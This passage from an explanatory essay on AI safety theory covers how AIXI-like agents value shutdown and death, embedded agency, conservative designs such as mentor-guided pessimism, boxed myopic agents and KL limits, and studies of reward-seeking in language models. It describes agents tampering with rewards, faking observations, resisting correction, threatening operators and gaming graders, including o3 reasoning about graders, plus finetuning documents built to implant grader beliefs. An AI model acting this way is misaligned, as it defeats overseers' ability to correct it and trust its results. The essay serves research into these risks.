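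Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 but that of the dangerous policy by only 1, because the agent loses 3 only on the steps it lives through. Those steps have a total weight of 1 under the safe policy and an expected total weight of 1/3 under the dangerous one. If the environment could not end, every policy would collect a reward at every step, so the subtraction would lower all their values equally. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change how the agent ranks policies, because the value of death stays at 0.

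The order can reverse even if all rewards remain positive. With 0.6 subtracted, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the two policies are worth 0.4 and about 0.47. Positive rewards make the agent avoid certain death, but it may still risk death for a higher reward.

Martin and colleagues point out that the designer can instead add an explicit death state and choose its reward. If that reward also falls by 3, from 0 to −3, the dangerous policy is worth −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3. The safe policy is worth −2, so it is better again.

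Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem when a task ends early. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, many programs that learn by imitation wrongly assign a value of zero to the state in which an episode ends. In one of the tasks, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode at once. The reward for each step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program with a built-in bias towards stopping does well in the second version and badly in the first, whatever it has learned.

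*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in trained agents. Agents given only positive rewards failed every task and always continued until the time limit. In a task that could end in several ways, agents given only negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose reward favoured neither continuing nor ending. A common remedy for negative rewards is to add an "alive bonus" at every step before the end. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that earlier work had not sufficiently stressed the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends lowering the value of the final state when rewards are positive and the agent should stay away from the end, and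 raising it when rewards are negative and the agent should finish quickly.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give the agent a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

### Survival as evidence of safety

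An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose it considers two possible environments and gives them equal weight. In the risky one, it has a 10% chance of dying on every step. The safe one produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the safe one's by 0.9. After fifty steps, the risky environment's weight is about 0.5%, and the agent estimates its chance of dying on the next step at about 0.05%.

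If the risky candidate is true, the real chance of death is still 10% at each step. Out of a thousand agents in that environment, about five would survive fifty steps, and each would be almost sure that it was safe. Their reasoning is correct given the starting weights, since most agents that survive this long are in the safe environment. But no experience can correct the mistake of the agents in the risky one.

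Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI in every risky computable environment. The ratio of the true environment's weight to its safe version's weight never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. If the agent keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that it will die on its present course approaches zero, whatever the true risk.

This applies only to the actions the agent takes. Suppose one action is always safe and another takes the agent over a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence from surviving a jump, and the two candidates keep their relative weights. It expects to live forever but can still believe that jumping would kill it.

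A supervisor's threat of shutdown becomes a weaker deterrent as the agent repeatedly takes an action without being caught, but it doesn't weaken in this way for an action the agent has never tried, such as interfering with its reward signal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program in the mixture may stop producing output because it is stuck in a loop, which has nothing to do with the agent's machine. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The mixture then gives only a minimum probability for each event, and the missing part could belong to any continuation. All the probability distributions that meet these minimums form a credal set.

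To compare policies, Wyeth and Hutter use the lowest expected return that any distribution in this set allows, which mathematicians call a Choquet integral. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so every policy has the same value as under the death interpretation. In the perilous environment, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 forever. The value V of always choosing action 2 then satisfies

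V = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × V)

which gives V = 4/3. The agent now prefers action 2, because at worst it gives as much as action 1.

There are other ways to treat the missing probability. Solomonoff normalisation, the most common repair, rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to one. The agent then ignores the possibility that the percepts will stop. Meulemans and colleagues also discuss the definition of value mentioned earlier, which counts rewards only in lives that never end. If an agent using this definition is certain that somebody will switch it off at step 1,000, every policy has a value of 0, so the agent is indifferent to what it does until then.

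| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, rewards lowered by 3 | Always 2, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Death state whose reward is lowered too | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Only endless lives count | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaled predictions | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, lowering all rewards no longer changes the agent's preference, because the worst case falls with them. But the preference now depends on the lowest reward the designer lists as possible. If the designer adds 0 to the list, action 2 is worth 2/3 again and the agent returns to the safe action, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

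The ignorance interpretation has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the value from below when the utility function and the predictions meet certain conditions. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-founded way to rescale the predictions. A designer therefore can't deduce an agent's attitude to shutdown from its rewards without also knowing how it handles missing probability.

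### An agent outside its own world

In all these versions, the machine that chooses the actions stays outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic and notes that they must be larger than the environments they reason about. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

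Suppose an anvil could fall on the agent's computer. AIXI can consider environments in which the percepts stop once the anvil falls, so it may have a reason to avoid it. But it has no hypothesis in which the computer produces its actions. If engineers harmlessly disturb the hardware and the computer outputs the wrong action, AIXI's formula takes that action as given, and AIXI learns only from the percept that follows. It therefore can't conclude from the fault that a heavier blow would leave it unable to choose at all.

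Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, studied an intermediate case they call a partially embedded agent, whose actions can affect its own observations, rewards or beliefs as well as the outside world. Using AIXIjs, they placed an approximation of AIXI in grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, with a reward dispenser and a blue tile that altered part of the agent. In one version, stepping on the tile fixed the reward signal at about 10¹⁶. In another, it rewrote the rule for computing rewards. In two others, it made every square look like one with a dispenser, first by replacing the agent's observations and then by changing the function that produces them.

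The agents didn't always find these opportunities, but with a long enough planning horizon they consistently used the tile. This is good evidence that deeper planning makes this kind of reward tampering more likely when the route is available. The planning program ran outside the grid and nothing on the grid could damage it, so the result gives no evidence about how an agent would treat its own processor.

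### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have one program predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. The agent's own actions count as evidence, because a program gains weight when it predicts them correctly.

In one very simple environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Whatever actions the agent takes, ordinary AIXI assigns the correct sequence of percepts a probability at least as large as the environment's prior weight. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next percept doesn't converge to 1, and the probability of the whole sequence of percepts goes to zero.

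Rescaling the predictions repairs this, so that they converge to the correct percept in every deterministic computable environment that never ends, whatever the actions. Rescaling leaves the relative probabilities of the percepts unchanged, so joint AIXI's error in the copying environment must come from the missing probability. Under the death interpretation, joint AIXI repeatedly expects a substantial chance of death in an environment that never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to random environments, but leave the question open.

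The proof uses an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, and joint AIXI might never produce one. The result therefore removes a guarantee without showing that the agent would behave badly.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle so that its candidate environments can contain agents as powerful as itself. But it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware or code. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest by describing an agent as only bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

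Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with a richer class of hypotheses, each a program that describes a whole universe, including the agent. A hypothetical device called the reflective universal inductor makes predictions that remain consistent even in universes whose inhabitants use the same device. The true universe, with the agent in it, is therefore among the hypotheses, which neither AIXI nor joint AIXI can guarantee.

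This framework distinguishes a broken computer from the end of the world. If the environment's probabilities sum to less than one, the shortfall is the chance that the world ends. A shortfall in the policy's probabilities is the chance that the agent fails to act and ceases to exist, as when its computer breaks. AIXI has hypotheses only about the environment, so it can represent the end of the world but not its own failure to act.

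The agent can also use its own choices to predict what similar machines will do. Suppose two identical agents share a power supply. Normal power gives each a reward of 0.6 and extra power gives 1, but if both draw extra power, the supply fails and both get 0. If an agent believes the other has a 10% chance of drawing extra power regardless of its own choice, it values extra power at 0.9 and takes it. If it believes its copy will make the same choice with probability 95%, it values extra power at 0.05 and takes normal power. An agent that favours simpler explanations leans towards the second belief, because a universe that runs one program twice is shorter to describe than one that runs two unrelated programs.

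Treating actions as evidence can also make mistaken beliefs harder to correct. An agent might believe that inspecting its hardware is a sign that the hardware is about to fail. Like an agent with the dogmatic prior, it would never carry out the inspection that could prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

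They leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals. Their ideal agent is also incomputable, and they don't know how much of its predictive accuracy an approximation would keep. The approximation's candidates would probably no longer include the true universe.

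## Changing the design to restrain the agent

The predictions of the last two sections follow from features of the agent that a designer can change. The agent maximises its average reward over the candidate environments, so it accepts a small risk of disaster if doing so still raises that average. It also counts rewards far into the future, which makes power over its surroundings useful. Finally, it values the reward it receives regardless of what produces it.

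### Pessimism with a mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* plans for a worst case instead of an average. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the candidate environments by their current weights.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these candidates predicts.
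4. It follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new action is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while a safe action is worth 0.5 under all of them. The expected value of the new action is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78

so a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two candidates, whose weights add up to 0.9. The worst case for the new action is then 0.8, and the agent takes it too. With β = 0.95 it has to keep the third candidate as well. The worst case drops to 0, and the agent chooses the safe action.

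On its own, such an agent might never learn whether the new action is good. The design therefore adds a mentor, whom the agent can ask to choose an action. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one candidate environment and one model of the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. It then calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were correct. The agent asks the mentor to act when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

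In the example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent asks the mentor if it draws the first candidate and a margin below 0.4, or the second and a margin below 0.3. The chance that it asks is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 16.5% per step. If the mentor then takes the new action and the result rules out the third candidate, the worst case rises to 0.8, and the agent will take the action by itself from then on.

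The theorems assume that the true environment is among the candidates, that the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually gets at least as high as the mentor's and its probability of asking the mentor goes to 0. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

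The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, leaving that step to the mentor if anyone takes it. The bound simplifies to

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where μ_E is a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the twin fits the history as well as the truth does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either finds something better or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses similar twins to paralyse an agent.

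This result is attractive because the designer doesn't have to be able to describe E. The class of candidates only has to include a program that detects it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻⁸ of 1. The paper suggests letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which would put more weight on the true environment and its twins.

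My main objection, which would apply to any rule of this kind, is that novelty can be good. The theorem treats an unprecedented cure exactly like an unprecedented disaster, so the mentor has to produce the first cure. The paper's informal answer is that people often miss patterns which their observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these. This is plausible, but the theorems guarantee only mentor-level performance.

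Pessimism also makes the agent less likely to test the reward signal. In the earlier example with 100 steps left, a Bayes-optimal agent runs the test once the signal hypothesis has a weight of about 4%. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses goes on working, because a test yields 79.2 in the worst case and ordinary work yields 80. With β = 0.95, it runs the test only if the signal hypothesis alone has more than 95% of the weight. That could still happen, for instance if an operator often types the wrong number, which is evidence against the world hypothesis. The paper presents its own version of this argument as motivation, not as conclusive.

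The bound on unprecedented events covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results about matching the mentor and asking less often hold only in the limit and leave open how often the agent asks before then. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study that question in a model where each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which falls to about 37% after a thousand rounds at 99.9% each. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary, risk-free setting, there is an algorithm whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking both go to 0 as the planned number of rounds grows.

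*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea behind an algorithm that lets an agent ask a mentor for help. The agent acts on what it has learned if the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and asks the mentor otherwise. It needs no reward signal in this model because all its feedback comes from the mentor.

### Short episodes in a sealed room

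*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* keeps the reward but changes how far ahead the agent looks and what it can affect. The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator types in an observation and a reward. Time is divided into episodes with a fixed maximum length, and the agent maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is counted as 0.

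Suppose an episode has 100 steps and good work earns 0.8 per step. An agent that persuades the operator to leave after step 60 gives up 32 units of reward from the remaining 40 steps. Anything the operator then does outside comes too late to affect the episode's rewards, so the agent has no reason to want it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power.

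A separate human mentor explores for BoMAI by taking over whole episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain as a result, up to a maximum of 1. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, as they would if the probability for episode i were 1/i, but not if it were 1/√i. BoMAI's reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's if its candidates include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

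The argument about the door assumes that the agent knows when its rewards become final. But the rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and the agent might be unsure whether the operator's number counts or the number stored there later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two have always matched, so the agent can't tell from its history which one counts. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that eventually alters the memory.

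BoMAI's prior is meant to favour the harmless hypothesis. It penalises candidate environments for the memory they use during an episode, but not for the memory they use between episodes. With a penalty factor of 0.01 per memory cell, a candidate that needs ten more cells than an otherwise equal one starts with 10⁻²⁰ times its weight. A model of the sealed room can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, but a model in which outside events affect the current rewards must also track those events, which should take more memory.

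The safety theorem depends on this last claim, which the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption. The assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can affect its current rewards through the outside world must use more memory than the true environment. If this holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models for good approaches 1 as the penalty gets more severe. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

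No proof covers the period before BoMAI settles on a harmless model. According to the paper, the agent will probably learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a reasonable guess, and the mentor could deliberately teach the agent this during mentor-led episodes.

The reward is also only as good as the operator's judgement. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. In a later episode, the operator could ask it for the best argument against its proposal, which would help them judge the next proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The paper describes this as a serious concern but not an extremely dangerous one, because the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That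 requires an operator who can resist a very persuasive system. The design also rules out any job that requires acting outside the room before the reward arrives, such as driving a car.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach lets the agent act freely but penalises it for behaving differently from a policy that people trust. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from a base policy b:

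KL(π ‖ b) = the average, over action sequences drawn from π, of ln[π(actions) / b(actions)]

The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the base policy is measured in nats. If the base policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the agent always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the agent has any chance of taking an action that the base policy never takes, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules out that action.

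An alternative, total variation distance, lacks this property. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event, so with a limit of 0.05, an agent could take a ruinous action 5% of the time even if the base policy never did.

Developers usually have only a model that imitates the trusted policy, such as a language model trained on human text, rather than the policy itself. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the trusted policy. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the imitation presses it one time in a thousand because its training data don't rule out that the person would. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the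 person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts the person with a mixture of all computable models. For each model of the person, the mixture also contains a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then pursues a high reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If each twin's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, the twins together keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight. After the event, the agent can act like the twins for any length of time while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. For Δ = 20, a lifetime limit of 14 nats would allow this.

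Δ is the extra program length needed to recognise the event, compute the agent's goal and specify how close to the maximum the agent must get. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so a simple event that has never happened before is often enough to make Δ small. More training data rules out some events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The person's good behaviour doesn't help, because the twins behave exactly as the person does until the event.

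Cohen and colleagues also looked for this weakness in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model then close to the state of the art, played a student in a written conversation and also served as the base policy. The agent played the teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a separate program rated each student reply. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

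The trained teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies that counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and continuing the pattern added very little. The 20-nat agent also learned to leave out blank lines so that more replies would fit. Another language model compared the transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

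A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a limit that looks strict per token can still allow a permanent change of behaviour.

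The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce. It doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons. Much stronger models have replaced Mixtral, and the size of the effect may differ in them. Better prediction alone shouldn't remove the effect, because the theorem already assumes an ideal predictor.

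Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the base policy instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts action A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, while another predicts A with 0.7 and C with 0.3. The pessimistic imitator gives A a probability of 0.7 and gives B and C 0. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. Averaging the two models with equal weight would give B a probability of 0.05, which an agent could amplify if B increased its expected reward.

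If the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL limit against the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit against the person. The designer can keep less probable models in the set to make the chance of ever dropping the true model as small as desired. The imitator then asks for help more often, but the cubes of its probabilities of asking still have a finite sum.

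In 2024, nobody knew how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues consider a collection of separately trained models a possible first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might not include a relevant hypothesis. They also accept that any limit of this kind may hold back a very capable agent.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

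Pessimism and KL limits make tampering less attractive or less likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a way to remove the gain from one kind of it. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward in state S when the reward program has settings Θ. At step k, a standard agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

so it can gain by changing the later settings. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent maximises

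R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

and judges every future state by the settings it has now.

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the initial settings wrongly add 1 for each rock and subtract 1 for each diamond. With two rocks and one diamond, a standard agent flips the diamond setting and pushes everything into the goal area, for a reward of 3 per step. If the agent instead scores outcomes by the current settings, that outcome is worth only 1, whether or not it flips the diamond setting. The two rocks alone are worth 2, so flipping the setting no longer looks like an improvement.

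The agent may still have reason to protect its mistaken settings. If it foresees that a correction by the user will make it remove the rocks later, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if it would always keep its present settings. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, so in the example it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had made agents safely interruptible in the same way, by having them ignore how interruptions would affect their later behaviour.

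*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for claims of this kind. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its utility. A recommendation system that maximises clicks can have a reason to change its users' opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. No such path runs through the settings of the agent that ignores future changes to them. But the agent plans with its own beliefs, and a diagram that is true of the real world can't rule out a mistaken hypothesis like the one about memory that is a concern for BoMAI.

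The result also requires that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the settings and decide whether to cooperate based on them, the agent may have an incentive to change the settings to gain their cooperation. An indifferent agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

Even when the assumptions hold, the agent can feed false information to an intact reward program. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world. A car that knows about the bug believes that it is still on the road, so it gains nothing from the false reading. This works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs correctly and some observations reveal real progress. It does not fix a badly specified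 reward function.

The agent could also treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward function, and take into account what it expects to learn when it plans. This gives it a reason to make the evidence more informative, which is usually desirable but could include interrogating the user by force. If the agent is wrong about how corrections relate to what the user wants, it may also ignore a valid correction.

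### Replacing the reward with a utility over histories

Wyeth and Hutter go further and drop the reward signal from the definition of the goal. Their version of AIXI maximises the expected value of a utility function u that assigns a number to each history, so percepts can consist of observations alone, with no separate reward signal for the agent to take over. Designers can still use a sum of rewards as u, and the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier are also special cases.

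For some choices of u, the agent has no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it on step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always gives slightly more utility, but never pressing the button gives none. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility almost exactly. A discounted count of the steps on which a lamp is lit is continuous, but a utility of 1 if the lamp never goes out and 0 otherwise is not, because no finite record can show that the lamp will never go out. The designer must also assign utilities to histories that end, which again raises the question of how the agent values shutdown.

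It is harder to write a u that expresses what people want in terms of actions and observations. An agent that values histories in which a camera shows clean floors can put a picture of them in front of the camera, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fakes its success. Power also remains useful to an agent with a utility function, since control over its surroundings can help it secure a favourable history just as it can help secure a reward. Wyeth and Hutter offer a way to state more kinds of goal, but they leave the user to choose a safe one.

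### The remedies compared

These changes affect different parts of the agent, so a designer can combine some of them. For example, an agent that judges plans by its current reward function could also use a reward based on its beliefs.

| Remedy | Part changed | Guarantee | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a mentor | How the agent weighs candidates, and who explores | Value eventually at least the mentor's; probably never the first to cause a given event | Avoids helpful novelty too; may need β extremely close to 1 |
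| Short episodes in a sealed room | Horizon and surroundings | Probably no reason, in the end, to affect the outside world | Unproven memory assumption; no guarantee early on; no work outside the room |
| KL limit against a learned imitation | Freedom to depart from a base policy | What the imitation never does stays impossible | Little protection after a simple new event |
| KL limit against a pessimistic imitation | The base policy | With high probability, at least as strict as a limit against the trusted person | Needs human help; no practical version in 2024 |
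| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | How the agent judges plans | No reason to influence the reward function, if it is private and depends only on states | False inputs, a wrong reward function and accidental changes |
| Utility over histories | The goal | An optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous | Somebody has to specify the utility; the agent can still fake observations |

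## Testing whether a trained model pursues reward

The remedies in the previous section assume that the designer has written the agent's goal into its formula. Developers of a language model instead score its answers with a grader, often a program that runs tests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training selects for reward by construction, but this doesn't establish that the trained model aims at reward, meaning that it chooses what to do because of what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

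### Turner's argument and its scope

Turner's case that trained systems usually don't aim at reward rests on how the training algorithm uses it. In the simplest method of the kind that developers apply to language models, called a policy gradient, each answer a changes the parameters by

α · R · ∇ ln π(a | h)

where α is a small step size, R is the reward, and ∇ ln π(a | h) is the direction that makes the same answer more likely next time. The reward only scales the change. The model need not perceive it or have any concept of it.

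The formula also shows why an agent may never learn to tamper with its reward. Suppose a single parameter controls the probability p that the agent tampers, and tampering gives 1 more unit of reward than ordinary work. The average update to that parameter is then α · p(1 − p) in the direction of more tampering. This is 0.25α at p = 0.5, but about 250,000 times smaller at p = 0.000001. AIXI can work out that tampering would increase its reward without ever having tried it, whereas a policy gradient can reinforce only what the model has done.

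*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If trained to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner expects training to produce agents that want something like the pizza instead.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right about programs that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, but it doesn't settle whether reward is the target in the model-free training of language models.

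The mechanism Turner describes could lead those models to pursue reward, although he doubts it will. A language model learns about tests and graders from its training text. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and this raises its score, the update strengthens that reasoning. In tests designed to elicit this, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. Whether the habit becomes a general aim is an empirical question.

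Turner later argued in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that when models cheat, they nearly always find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake. One commenter largely agrees and doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. But the commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If that tendency kept growing, the commenter thinks, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer would.

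### Why good behaviour cannot decide the question

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI use a broader concept than Turner's. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be the scorer in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release. A boat-racing program that circles forever to hit targets worth points doesn't count, because it doesn't represent a grader. A model can be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

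Suppose a model reports honestly that it couldn't finish a task. It may do so because its developers want honesty, because it expects a grader to reward honesty, or out of habit. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the grader and the developer want different things:

| What guides the model | Both want honesty | Grader wants the task finished, developer wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, developer wants the task finished |
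|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's intention | Honest | Honest | Finishes by lying |
| The grader's approval | Honest | Finishes by lying | Honest |
| A habit of honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest |

More training on cases like those in the first column can't help, because all three models get the same reward, which gives the algorithm no basis for selecting one over the others. Penalising a lie may not help either, since a reward-seeking model could learn only that graders check for lies in that kind of task.

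### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

Højmark and colleagues create the other two columns by changing what a model believes about its grader. They finetune the model (train it a little further) on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it, so the finetuned model has no behaviour to imitate. They use finetuning rather than stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

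Most of the experiments use harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension.

At first the researchers implanted one preference at a time, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model trained to please users could infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

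The final method therefore puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Each authority gets about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so neither has the advantage of more text. The tests pit the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

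To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points against users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and note that this version had still moved towards users compared with the original model. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the sign of a small gap is less reliable than a change in the gap.

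### The o3 checkpoints

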